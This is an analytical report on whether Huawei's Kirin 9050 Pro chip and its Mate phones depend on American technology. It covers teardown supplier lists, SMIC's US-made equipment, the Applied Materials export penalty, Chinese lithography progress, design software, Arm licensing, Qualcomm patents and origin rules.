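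Geekerwan's more thorough examination in October, which Bùi reported, dealt with the processor. Among the new Mate 90 phones, only the Pro Max has the Kirin 9050 Pro (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*), so a teardown of the Mate 90 or Mate 90 Pro might not apply to it. By early December, nobody seems to have published a supplier list for the Mate XT 2 or the Mate 90 Pro Max.

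The closest substitute is what analysts found in Huawei's phones of the previous two years:

| Part | Makers identified | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Samsung; CXMT | Mate 80 Pro and Pro Max |
| Storage | SK Hynix | Mate XTs |
| Radio amplifiers, switches and filters | Vanchip, Maxscend, OnMicro, Huaying | Mate XTs |
| Power management | HiSilicon, AWINIC, SGMicro, Kinetic Technologies | Mate XTs |
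| Main camera sensor | SmartSens | Mate 70 Pro Plus |
| Display | BOE | Mate XTs |
| Motion sensor | Bosch Sensortec | Mate XTs |
| Satellite modem | CETC | Mate XTs |

Most of these companies are Chinese. Samsung and SK Hynix are Korean, and Bosch is German. Kinetic Technologies, which began in San Jose, California, may be American. TechInsights found one of its voltage converters in both the Pura X and the Mate XTs. The published lists don't give the factory, and a company with American roots may have foreign owners or make its chips in Asia. Still, anyone claiming that Huawei's phones no longer contain American parts has to account for this converter.

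The Mate XTs also contains a voltage regulator from OmniVision, which began in California too. A Chinese company bought OmniVision in 2019, so most analysts would now count it as Chinese.

Even for the Mate XTs, the published information has large gaps. Electronics360 names no maker for six of the ten most expensive items on its list: the working memory, two cameras and the three parts of the frame. Those six account for $222 of the ten items' total cost of about $561.

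For the Mate XT 2, none of the makers of the parts in the table have been published, and several features are new. ChinaTechNews' *Sanctions Be Damned* (2026) lists a screen that blocks the view from the side, a third-generation "Red Maple" colour camera and an outer display under "Basalt Kunlun" glass. BOE is a reasonable guess for the folding display, given its role in the Mate XTs, but the privacy screen uses a different pixel layout and could come from another company. Kurnal took apart an earlier Red Maple sensor and thought its circuits resembled TSMC's 65 nm process, but did not identify the maker.

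Kunlun is Huawei's own brand, so the glass's manufacturer cannot be identified from the name. Corning, an American company, is a leading supplier of phone glass, but nothing published about the Mate XT 2 suggests that Huawei bought from it. Phoenix urged caution about the phone as a whole at the launch, and that caution is still justified three months later, although the older teardowns suggest that any American parts are few and cheap.

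## Records of the machines and materials used in production

A teardown can identify the maker of a component such as a radio switch, but it can't show which machines produced a chip. Evidence that any of those machines were American has to come from sales records, licence applications, official investigations and leaks. These sources leave no serious doubt that SMIC, the likely manufacturer of the Kirin 9050 Pro, owns and runs American machines. No published record places one of them on the production line for this chip, so their use there is a strong inference.

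The claim that nobody used American machines to make the chip would be false if the factory used one for even a single operation. A wafer at the 7 nm level goes through hundreds of operations over several months.

### Suppliers at each step

Five companies sell an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The estimate comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the bipartisan US House Select Committee on the CCP. All five companies gave the committee sales data for 2022 to early 2025, so its figures are among the best available on who supplies Chinese chipmakers. The committee wants much tighter export controls, which is a reason to treat its conclusions with more caution than its figures.

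The main suppliers at each step are:

| Step | American | Dutch, Japanese and other | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None for complete machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Aishengna |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Kokusai | Naura, Piotech |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Sumitomo Heavy Industries, Nissin | Kingstone, CETC |
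| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | Skyverse, RSIC |
| Wafer bonding | Few | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany), Tokyo Electron | Piotech |

Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking equipment for China to replace. SMIC's 7 nm-class processes need immersion DUV machines, which keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and nearly all of these come from ASML. No American company sells a complete machine, but ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, builds many of the lasers that produce the 193 nm light. Gigaphoton of Japan is the main alternative supplier.

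Chinese companies have come closest to their foreign rivals in etching. AMEC has long said that chipmakers use its etching machines on 5 nm lines. Deposition is more uneven, because a chip needs many kinds of film, and a supplier may match foreign rivals for one kind and make no machine for another. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium smartphone*, judged the machines from AMEC and Naura less comprehensive and less sophisticated than American ones. The Kirin 9050 Pro came two and a half years later, so both companies have had time to improve.

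An ion implanter fires charged atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, into the silicon to control where and how well it conducts. Every transistor needs this step. Applied Materials leads the market, and Chinese suppliers entered it late. Inspection may be China's weakest area after lithography. At 7 nm, a machine has to find faults a few dozen nanometres wide across a whole wafer, fast enough to keep up with production. A factory that can't find its faults is very unlikely to make such chips in volume, even though the inspection machine leaves nothing in the chip itself.

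The new Kirin also needs wafer bonding, which depends less on American machines because the leading suppliers are European and Japanese. It isn't publicly known whose bonding machines Huawei's partners used. However, the American company Applied Materials is the largest supplier of the polishing machines that make wafers flat enough to bond, ahead of Ebara of Japan and Hwatsing of China.

Chinese toolmakers held 14% of China's market for chipmaking equipment in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Those figures cover all chip factories, including many that make much simpler chips than the Kirin. The share at 7 nm was presumably lower and has presumably risen since.

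### American machines in SMIC's factories

SMIC publishes little that would settle the matter. Its accounts give total spending on equipment but don't list the machines used for each process. Chinese customs statistics break down imported machines by type, country of origin and province, but not by buyer. A Dutch lithography machine imported into Shanghai could be for SMIC or Hua Hong, and for a 7 nm or a 28 nm line.

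The most detailed record comes from a penalty case against Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for exporting machines to China illegally. This was the second-highest penalty the US Bureau of Industry and Security had ever imposed (BIS, 2026). BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) states that SMIC bought 180 machines from the company for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. SMIC installed all of them in its Chinese factories, where many "remain in operation to this day". Most of these sales needed no licence at the time.

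The penalty concerned later shipments of ion implanters. Applied Materials used to build the core of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship it straight to SMIC. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it would need a licence for such shipments. Applied Materials had already prepared an alternative, which it called "dual-build". Its Gloucester plant would partly assemble each machine and send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test it, then ship it to China. BIS concluded that the equipment was still of US origin and needed a licence.

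According to the order, equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million, reached SMIC by this route between March 2021 and June 2022. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020. The order lists six SMIC subsidiaries that received implanters from Applied Materials after that date, including Semiconductor Manufacturing South China (SMIC South).

The House Select Committee on the CCP locates SMIC's 7 nm lines at SMIC South. Together, the two documents show that American implanters went to the subsidiary that most likely makes Huawei's best chips. They don't show that the implanters are used on the 7 nm lines, since SMIC South has also made 14 nm chips and the order does not match each machine to a process. This is still far better evidence than a leak, because BIS drew on Applied Materials' own emails and documents, and the company paid twice the value of the equipment to settle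 the case.

The committee's figures show that SMIC's Beijing business was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. Four of the five also had other SMIC units, including SMIC South, among their 30 largest. Three of the five toolmakers are American, so at least two American companies must have had several large customers within the SMIC group.

Some of this trade was licensed. One toolmaker, which the committee does not name, applied for 196 licences to export to SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Another toolmaker applied for 66 licences over nearly the same period, and BIS approved 39. Until the rules tightened, BIS applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below.

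The committee thought the approved items were very likely not for advanced production, though it did not receive details of them, so these approvals do not amount to permission to make Kirin chips. But many machines can be used for both older and more advanced chips. A cleaning or implanting machine that SMIC bought for 28 nm chips may also work on a 7 nm line. The committee warns that Chinese companies can move such machines from one factory to another, but it gives no example of SMIC doing so.

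### From SMIC to the Kirin 9050 Pro

The only direct evidence about a Huawei phone chip concerns the Kirin 9000s of 2023. Koc and Hawkins reported for Bloomberg that SMIC made the chip with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research and technology from ASML, according to people with knowledge of the matter. Some of these people said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the United States banned such sales in October 2022.

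Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and its report gives no machine models or numbers. Applied Materials declined to comment, and SMIC, Huawei and Lam Research did not respond. The account fits well with the BIS order published two years later, which documents large purchases by SMIC in the period the sources described.

Citing TechRadar, 24 Kanal reported in its coverage of the Kirin 9050 Pro that SemiAnalysis had examined the previous generation of chips and found that SMIC still used ASML's immersion machines and American equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research, bought before October 2022. If SemiAnalysis did establish this, Bloomberg's finding would also apply to the N+3 process.

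There are good reasons to doubt 24 Kanal's attribution of this statement to SemiAnalysis. The free part of the June 2026 study by STEEL Team and colleagues doesn't name the makers of SMIC's machines, and they couldn't have been identified from microscope images of a chip. The companies and the cut-off date match those in Bloomberg's 2024 story, so the information may well have come from there and been misattributed. 24 Kanal also wrongly describes N+3 as a TSMC process. SemiAnalysis may have made the statement elsewhere, but until someone finds it, the passage adds little to what Bloomberg reported.

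The machines used to make the Kirin 9050 Pro have to be inferred from its manufacturing process. SMIC apparently made one of the chip's two dies with N+2, the process used for the Kirin 9000s, and the other with the closely related N+3. To make the new chip without American machines, SMIC would have had to replace all those on these lines within about three years.

That is unlikely because engineers develop a process around the behaviour of particular machines. An etching machine from another supplier may cut a slightly different profile, and the factory then has to adjust the neighbouring steps and test the result over many wafers. At 7 nm this can take many months for one type of machine.

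SMIC also had little reason to remove US-made machines from a working line. Huawei's AI chips compete with the Kirin for China's scarce advanced chipmaking capacity, and LogicFolding requires more wafers, as Pan and Baptista reported. A factory so short of capacity would more likely keep its working US-made machines and add Chinese ones as it expanded.

SMIC very likely made the Kirin 9050 Pro partly on American machines. It could in principle have built a separate line for the chip without American equipment, but nobody seems to have reported such a line in mass production at 7 nm. Huawei has not mentioned one either, though it would have every reason to publicize it. The main uncertainty is how many American machines SMIC used, because Chinese machines may now handle a fair number of the etching, cleaning and deposition steps.

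### Spare parts, servicing and software

The American machines that SMIC already owns keep it dependent on American companies, because they need constant maintenance. The plasma inside an etching machine slowly erodes the parts around the wafer, and lasers, pumps and valves wear out. Engineers have to recalibrate the machines regularly, and the control software needs corrections and updates, especially when the factory changes its process. But this dependence gives those companies less control over SMIC's production than monthly deliveries of chips would.

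The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that a chipmaker cannot keep its production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers. SMIC's experience since October 2022 is a test of this claim, because new US rules that month barred American engineers from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence. Applied Materials and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from China, according to Koc and Hawkins, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers.

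The loss of American engineers evidently did not stop SMIC from making the Kirin 9000s or moving on to N+3. This is good evidence for the narrower reading of Huawei's claim, that no American supplier can halt production of the chip.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because SMIC was never completely cut off from US suppliers. Applied Materials continued to request licences for shipments to SMIC through 2023 and also shipped items that it understood to fall outside US jurisdiction, according to BIS. Parts that arrived legally for an older production line could have kept a newer one running. SMIC may have bought other parts second-hand, had them copied in China or stocked up before the rules changed. Stockpiled parts take time to run out, so the effect of a cut-off may take years to appear.

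Dutch and Japanese support has been more important than American support in recent years, at least for machines from those countries. In early 2024, Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing that is undergoing a major upgrade, according to press reports cited by the committee. In 2024, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion.

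The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allied countries to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment by threatening to apply US controls to their machines if they don't. It would also cut off repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

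The Dutch government is fighting the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December, as quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious interest in disagreements between Washington and its allies, but Jetten's opposition is well documented elsewhere. If the bill became law and the Netherlands complied, SMIC would find it much harder to adapt than it did after 2022, since it has no comparable replacement for ASML's machines.

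### Chinese lithography machines

According to Pan and Baptista, Yu told reporters on 29 September that China's advanced chipmaking still relied on DUV machines and that Chinese manufacturers were still working towards EUV, which he called "valuable". He spoke about China in general and did not name ASML. But ASML has 98.7% of the immersion DUV machine market, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), so an advanced Chinese factory that uses DUV machines almost certainly uses ASML's.

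ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and above, can work at nodes down to 5 nm, and the Dutch government restricted their export to China in late 2023. The older NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips less efficiently, and ASML needed a US licence only for sales to certain advanced factories, including SMIC South. Other Chinese buyers could order it freely. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that their orders nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and China bought 70% of all the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024.

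China began producing its own immersion lithography machines only in the summer of 2026. A Reuters story of 29 July, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna. This state-owned company was founded in August 2023 with capital of seven billion yuan and has no website. It has absorbed teams from two lithography developers, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. The story repeats The Information's estimate of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The customers include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

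Accounts differ on how far the programme had got by then. Reuters' source expected the machines to need further testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, the number The Information had expected for the whole year. Either the programme was ahead of schedule or DIGITIMES reported planned deliveries as completed ones. Both accounts describe machines at an early stage. In factory validation, a chipmaker runs test wafers to check whether a machine is good enough for production, in this case at 28 nm.

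Moving from there to 7 nm is difficult. A machine that can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure can help make a 7 nm chip through repeated patterning, but each new pattern must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Analysts at JP Morgan, quoted in the same Reuters story, pointed out that having a handful of machines does not mean they are fit for mass production. Mass production requires accurate alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. The optics are a particular obstacle. ASML buys its lenses from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss, and Chinese toolmakers have nothing of the same quality, according to the House committee.

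The forecast dates for Chinese machines are far off but may prove too pessimistic. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion DUV at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The headline of James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, gives 2038 for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. Production started a month after the first forecast. This doesn't refute the forecast, since five machines under test are far from commercial scale, but 20 working machines in 2027 would make it look doubtful. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap set a 2025 target for domestic immersion machines, which now looks only a little too ambitious.

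Aishengna's machines were almost certainly not used to make the first Kirin 9050 Pro chips. The phone went on sale in September, and a wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory, not counting bonding and packaging, so SMIC must have started the wafers for the launch by early summer. At that time, the first Chinese machines were at best arriving for tests. SMIC was testing an earlier prototype from Yuliangsheng in 2025, but a factory wouldn't normally use a prototype to make its scarcest product.

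Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, but that it was still years from production. The Kirin 9050 Pro was in mass production well before such a machine could have been used to make it.

### Photoresist and other materials

Materials leave more evidence in a finished chip than machines do, but only if they stay in it. After every lithography step, the factory strips off the photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that takes up the pattern, so no laboratory can tell from the chip whose photoresist SMIC used.

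Judging by market share, the photoresist SMIC uses for the chip is probably Japanese. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion DUV lithography, according to the summary of James's article. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm dominate the market. Zhuhai Cornerstone, another affiliate of SiCarrier, began making photoresist and other chipmaking chemicals in 2022, the House Select Committee on the CCP reports. Given SiCarrier's ties to Huawei, Cornerstone could have a larger share at SMIC than in the market as a whole, but nothing published establishes that SMIC uses its products at 7 nm.

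Photoresist is in one respect a more immediate vulnerability than machines, because it usually keeps for less than a year and SMIC cannot rely on stock from before the sanctions. Japan is the country that could interrupt the supply. American companies also sell materials for chipmaking, including Qnity, formerly DuPont's electronics business, and Entegris, which makes filters and specialty chemicals. No published record seems to connect their products to SMIC's 7 nm lines.

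The package is easier to examine because its materials remain in place. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the base of the Kirin 9030's package contains Ajinomoto build-up film, an insulating layer between the fine copper wires that link the chip to the circuit board. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, developed the film and supplies nearly the whole world market. Engineers sometimes use the brand name for any film of this type, so the identification is weaker than one based on a maker's mark.

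Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of the Kirin 9050 Pro's package. Huawei had less than a year between the two chips, and a replacement film would have to survive years of heating and cooling without cracking or peeling away from the copper. The new chip therefore probably contains the Japanese film too. That would count against a claim that the chip is all-Chinese, but it would be consistent with a claim that the chip has no American parts.

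## Design software, instruction set and patents

Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with software, the CPU runs an instruction set that another company probably owns, and the modem uses inventions that other companies have patented. These leave even less trace than photoresist, and a laboratory won't find them in the Kirin 9050 Pro's package, so the evidence comes mostly from contracts, company statements and product release dates.

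### What the design software does

Design software turns engineers' code into a chip layout in stages. Synthesis chooses standard cells from the foundry's library, placement puts each cell near those it exchanges signals with, and routing connects them through more than a dozen layers of wiring.

Timing analysis then checks whether signals will arrive before the next clock tick. The calculated delays are estimates, because transistors vary and their speed changes with temperature, so designers leave a margin. If they have to add another 5% to the clock period because their software is less accurate, a core that could have reached 3.1 GHz can only run at about 2.95 GHz. Mediocre software won't necessarily prevent a company from making a chip, but it can make the chip slower or larger.

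Verification takes up much of the engineers' time. Simulators run test programs on the design before any silicon exists, and other programs check that the network of cells still does what the original description specified. Final checks compare the layout with the foundry's rules. A mistake that these checks miss can delay the chip by months and require a new set of masks, so few companies want to be the first to rely on an unproven tool.

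This caution helps Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA keep roughly three quarters of the world market. They also work with the leading foundries for years before a new process is ready. The foundry supplies a design kit, a set of files describing how its transistors and wires behave, and the software's results are only as accurate as that description. For example, STEEL Team and colleagues point out that the narrow gaps between cells on SMIC's N+3 process change the electrical behaviour of nearby transistors, which the kit has to model accurately. A Chinese competitor therefore needs a foundry's cooperation as well as good programmers.

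### Which tools did Huawei use?

American suppliers have needed a licence to sell Huawei design software since May 2019, so later US restrictions on such software made little difference to the company. A 2022 rule covered tools for a newer type of transistor than the ones in Kirin chips. In 2025 Washington imposed much broader limits on software sales to China, then lifted them less than two months later as part of a trade deal over rare earths. Huawei still had no access to the software because of the Entity List, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.

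In the company's best-known statement about its own tools, Xu Zhijun, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in February 2023 that Huawei and Chinese software firms had largely replaced foreign tools for designing chips at 14 nm and on older processes with larger features. He said they would finish testing the replacements that year. But the Kirin 9000s, a 7 nm-class chip, went on sale that August, and its engineers must have finished the design long before. The tools Xu described therefore can't account for it, so Huawei either had better, undisclosed software or was still using American programs.

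Later releases of Chinese design software don't settle the matter. In October 2025 Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, launched two programs that attracted a lot of attention in China. They are for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards, which is much easier than laying out a processor. Empyrean, China's largest supplier of chip design software, is strongest in analogue circuits and display panels.

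STEEL Team and colleagues consider it clear that Huawei had domestic design tools by the time of the Kirin 9000s, because it shipped several processors while cut off from Western suppliers. That is likely, but it doesn't follow that Huawei used only domestic tools. In April 2019, six weeks before the Entity List decision, TSMC announced that its 5 nm design kit was complete and that American design tools supported it. Huawei was one of the first two customers for that process, so it must have had software good enough for 5 nm. SMIC's 7 nm-class processes came later but are less dense, so Huawei could probably have designed chips for them with an old copy of the same software.

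It is not known whether Huawei could still run old copies of American design software. Companies usually license this software for about three years at a time, and it stops working when a licence server no longer authorises it. Huawei may have held longer licences, or someone may have bypassed the licence check. Chinese customers under US export restrictions have obtained American tools before. In a case that did not involve Huawei, Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling its products to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the US Entity List.

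Analysts found only one cell library in the Kirin 9030, which is weak evidence that the design software was limited. A foundry has to measure or simulate every cell at many voltages and temperatures, so a second library roughly doubles that work. The layout program then also has to choose between small cells and fast ones along each path. Using one library would reduce the work for SMIC and its software partners but make critical paths slower. However, the analysts sampled only a few small areas, and a second library could exist elsewhere on the chip.

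LogicFolding is better evidence of domestic tools, because ordinary layout programs place cells on a single layer. Software for a folded chip must assign each cell to one of the two dies and check the timing across both. If each die can turn out slow, typical or fast, there are nine combinations to check instead of three. Synopsys and Cadence launched their main products for stacked chips in 2020 and 2021, after Huawei had lost access, so no licence from before the sanctions would have included them.

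Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype tool for LogicFolding. In June 2026, STEEL Team and colleagues described the tool as recently announced. It probably came too late for the Kirin 9050 Pro, whose wafers were entering the factory at about that time. STEEL Team and colleagues also caution that such a tool is far from a replacement for everything Synopsys or Cadence sells.

Even a folded design doesn't rule out American software. University researchers have used ordinary commercial programs to design stacked chips for years. They shrink the cells so that two layers' worth fit on one, let the program place them, and then use their own code to divide them between the layers. Huawei could have done something similar with an old Cadence program. It most likely used its own software for the folding and American programs for an unknown share of the remaining work.

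American suppliers would have little power over the chip in either case. For seven years they have needed a licence to sell Huawei updates, and in that time Huawei has released a series of processors.

### Arm's instruction set and Huawei's cores

An instruction set doesn't specify how the circuits carry out the instructions, so two companies can build completely different cores that run the same program. For example, Huawei's Kunpeng 916 server chip uses Arm's ready-made Cortex-A72 core, while the Kunpeng 920 uses a core that Huawei designed for the same family of instructions, according to the technical notes on Huawei processors at jia.je.

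Huawei has not said publicly which instruction set the new chip's Lingxi cores run. The architecture diagram it showed in October names the CPU, a task scheduler and a "Lingxi microcore", according to the Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily, whose report mentions no instruction set. The cores almost certainly use Arm's instruction set. Developers would have had to rebuild much of the software on Huawei's phones for a different one, and Huawei is very unlikely to have left that out of its launch presentation.

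The version of the Arm instruction set is harder to determine. Saleem, in *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, and Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro* both list the previous flagship as an Armv8 processor. Arm introduced Armv8 in 2011 and its successor, Armv9, in 2021. The notes at jia.je also list instruction features for what appears to be the Kirin X90, Huawei's laptop chip. These features include several late additions to Armv8 but not SVE2, the vector instructions that came with Armv9.

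Speed tests suggest that Lingxi is a new name for a revised core, not a new design. The chip's single-core score rose by about as much as its clock speed, so the core does hardly more work per clock cycle than its predecessor. The best guess is therefore that it uses the Armv8 instruction set. Armv9 is also possible, especially if Huawei developed the custom Armv9 processors in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware reports that the analyst Jon Peddie attributes those processors to Huawei, but the computing centre has not disclosed who developed them.

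Huawei probably designed the larger cores itself. The nine cores of the Kirin 9030 Pro run 14 threads, or streams of instructions, because the five larger cores handle two each. Phoenix reports that Lingxi also supports multithreading, whereas Arm's finished phone cores run only one thread each. STEEL Team and colleagues also put the 9030 Pro's fastest core at about the level of Arm's Cortex-X2 from 2021, and found that Arm's newer C1 Ultra does 45% more work per clock cycle. Huawei would have had little reason to use a weaker core if it could have bought the C1 Ultra. The small cores run one thread each, so the threading evidence doesn't apply to them.

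#### When US rules apply to Arm

Arm is based in Cambridge, England, but US export rules can cover foreign technology that contains enough controlled American content or derives directly from certain American technology. In May 2019 Arm told its staff to stop working with Huawei because Arm's designs contained US-origin technology. By October its lawyers had concluded that Armv8 and its successor were of British origin, and Arm said it could continue to supply Huawei. Tom's Hardware also describes Armv8 and Armv9 as outside the US trade ban.

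That conclusion concerns the instruction sets and doesn't necessarily apply to Arm's finished cores. Arm has a large design centre in Austin, Texas, whose engineers developed several of its fastest phone cores. Export controls can also apply because a core is too powerful. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its best server cores to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected the US and UK governments to refuse permission.

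Huawei needs much less from Arm if it designs its own cores. In 2019 it said it held a permanent licence for Armv8, which would let it keep developing such cores without further help. The contract is not public, and neither is any agreement on Armv9. A permanent licence would protect Huawei from a sudden cut-off but would not entitle it to every future version. Huawei's use of the instruction set thus makes it dependent on foreign technology, but mainly from a British company, so it is only a weak argument against a claim about American components.

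#### Licensed circuits

Chip designers also buy finished circuits for routine tasks such as connecting the processor to its memory. The leading supplier is Synopsys, an American company. Dates are more helpful than microscope images for judging whether Huawei's circuits came from an American supplier. The Kirin 9030 Pro works with LPDDR5X memory, a standard published in 2021, two years after the US restricted American companies from supplying Huawei. The part of such a circuit that drives the electrical signals also has to suit a particular factory process, and the N+3 process is newer than the memory standard.

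Huawei therefore can't have reused, unchanged, a Synopsys memory interface bought before the sanctions. It could have extended older Synopsys code or bought an interface from a Chinese supplier. No published licence or court case seems to show an American-designed circuit in the Kirin 9050 Pro. This slightly supports Huawei's claim, although licensing contracts are normally secret.

### Patents in the modem

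A patent lets its owner forbid others to use an invention in a given country for a limited time. A company that designs every component itself may still need a patent owner's permission. A phone's modem and a mast have to encode signals in the same way, so the industry writes the method into a shared standard. If somebody has patented part of that method, every compatible phone has to use the invention. These are standard-essential patents, and their owners usually promise to license them to anyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

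Qualcomm and Huawei both own many such patents. They can sue each other's customers or sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents and may require one to pay the difference. Huawei first paid Qualcomm for patents in 2001, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026). In 2020 they settled a dispute, and Huawei agreed to pay $1.8 billion in overdue fees. ITPro's *Qualcomm and Huawei end licensing spat* notes that US rules still barred Huawei from buying Qualcomm's chips at the time.

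Huawei could legally keep using American inventions while the US government cut off its access to American products. Patents are already public, and licensing one does not require anyone to deliver chips, code or drawings.

A phone maker that designs its own modem still needs patent licences. Apple has been replacing Qualcomm's modems in its phones with its own, yet it renewed its patent agreement with Qualcomm in September 2026, according to a headline quoted alongside Li Na's report for Yicai. Huawei has signed more than 270 patent licences with companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, according to the same report.

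#### The Qualcomm agreement of October 2026

On 5 October 2026 Huawei and Qualcomm announced a new multi-year cross-licence covering 5G, computing, AI and networking (Huawei, 2026). Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents. Regulators must still approve the transaction, according to the joint release, *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), which does not mention LogicFolding.

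The claim that Qualcomm's licence covers LogicFolding patents came from Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026), which presented the deal as a win for Huawei that helped validate its chipmaking. Bloomberg cited a Huawei spokesperson on the scope of the agreement. The next day, in a statement on its website reported by Phoenix, Qualcomm called the claims about LogicFolding untrue and rejected reports that it was the net payer under the licence. Downing repeated Bloomberg's account on 7 October.

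Qualcomm's denial deserves more weight than the original report because it is specific and on the record. It doesn't quite settle the matter, because the terms are confidential and a broad licence for computing patents might well include some on stacked chips even if nobody negotiated over them. Both companies also have an interest in how the licence is seen, since Huawei gains prestige if an American rival appears to need its invention, and Qualcomm has to answer to politicians in Washington who would dislike the idea.

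Even if Bloomberg was right, the deal would not show whether the Kirin 9050 Pro contains American technology, because Qualcomm would be licensing a Huawei invention. The licence would also not show that Huawei's manufacturing is good, since a patent can be valuable even if its owner makes the product badly.

In its exchange with Qualcomm, Huawei is still taking a licence to American patents, a month after launching a chip that some newspapers described as free of American technology. If Qualcomm is not the net payer, either the payments cancel out or Huawei pays more than it receives.

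### Designed by Huawei, but free of American technology?

Huawei can design a chip itself and still depend on American technology, as it did with the Kirin 9000 in 2020. The US Commerce Department complained that year that Huawei was still using American design software, and the chip's modem needed the same kinds of patent licence as other companies' modems. The Kirin 9050 Pro contains more of Huawei's own work, especially in the CPU and GPU, and may well contain no American-designed circuits. But its modem almost certainly relies on American patents, and Huawei has not shown that it designed the chip without American software.

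## What US and Chinese rules count as an American chip

Chinese customs officials decide whether a chip is American by where its wafer was made. US export law also covers many foreign-made chips because of the US machines and software used to make them. A chip can therefore be "entirely free of any US-made components", as Amir's headline put it, and still be subject to US export controls.

### Chinese customs and the wafer factory

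In April 2025 China imposed retaliatory tariffs on American goods, and importers did not know how these applied to chips that pass through several countries. On 11 April the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed trade body, told its members that a chip's origin is the place where a factory fabricates its wafer, whether or not the chip has been packaged. The notice, reported in *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), relies on the customs principle that a product's origin depends on where its four-digit tariff code changes. Blank silicon wafers and integrated circuits have different codes, so a chip originates where a factory turns one into the other. Cutting the wafer into dies and packaging them does not change the code again.

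The designer's nationality does not matter. CGTN's *China's tariff on chips is not as widespread as you might think* (2025) gives the example of AMD and Nvidia, American companies whose Taiwanese-made processors do not count as American. Chips from NXP's US factories do count as American, although the company is Dutch. Chen, of the South China Morning Post, expected the notice to help Chinese foundries and possibly undermine President Trump's plan to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

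The notice gives advice on customs declarations for imported chips, so it doesn't apply to a Kirin made in China. But it is the closest thing to an official definition of "US-made", and under that definition the phrase rules out little.

### How US export rules reach foreign-made goods

The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. *Part 734* defines which items are "subject to" them. These include everything in the United States and every US-origin item "wherever located", so an American radio chip remains under US jurisdiction in a Shenzhen warehouse. Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the type of item, the destination and the customer.

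#### American content

A foreign-made product can come under the regulations because of the American goods inside it. The de minimis rule sets the limit:

American share = value of controlled US-origin content / total value of the product

The product is subject to the regulations if this share exceeds 25%, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Only controlled content counts, so an exporter must look up each American item's export classification, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*.

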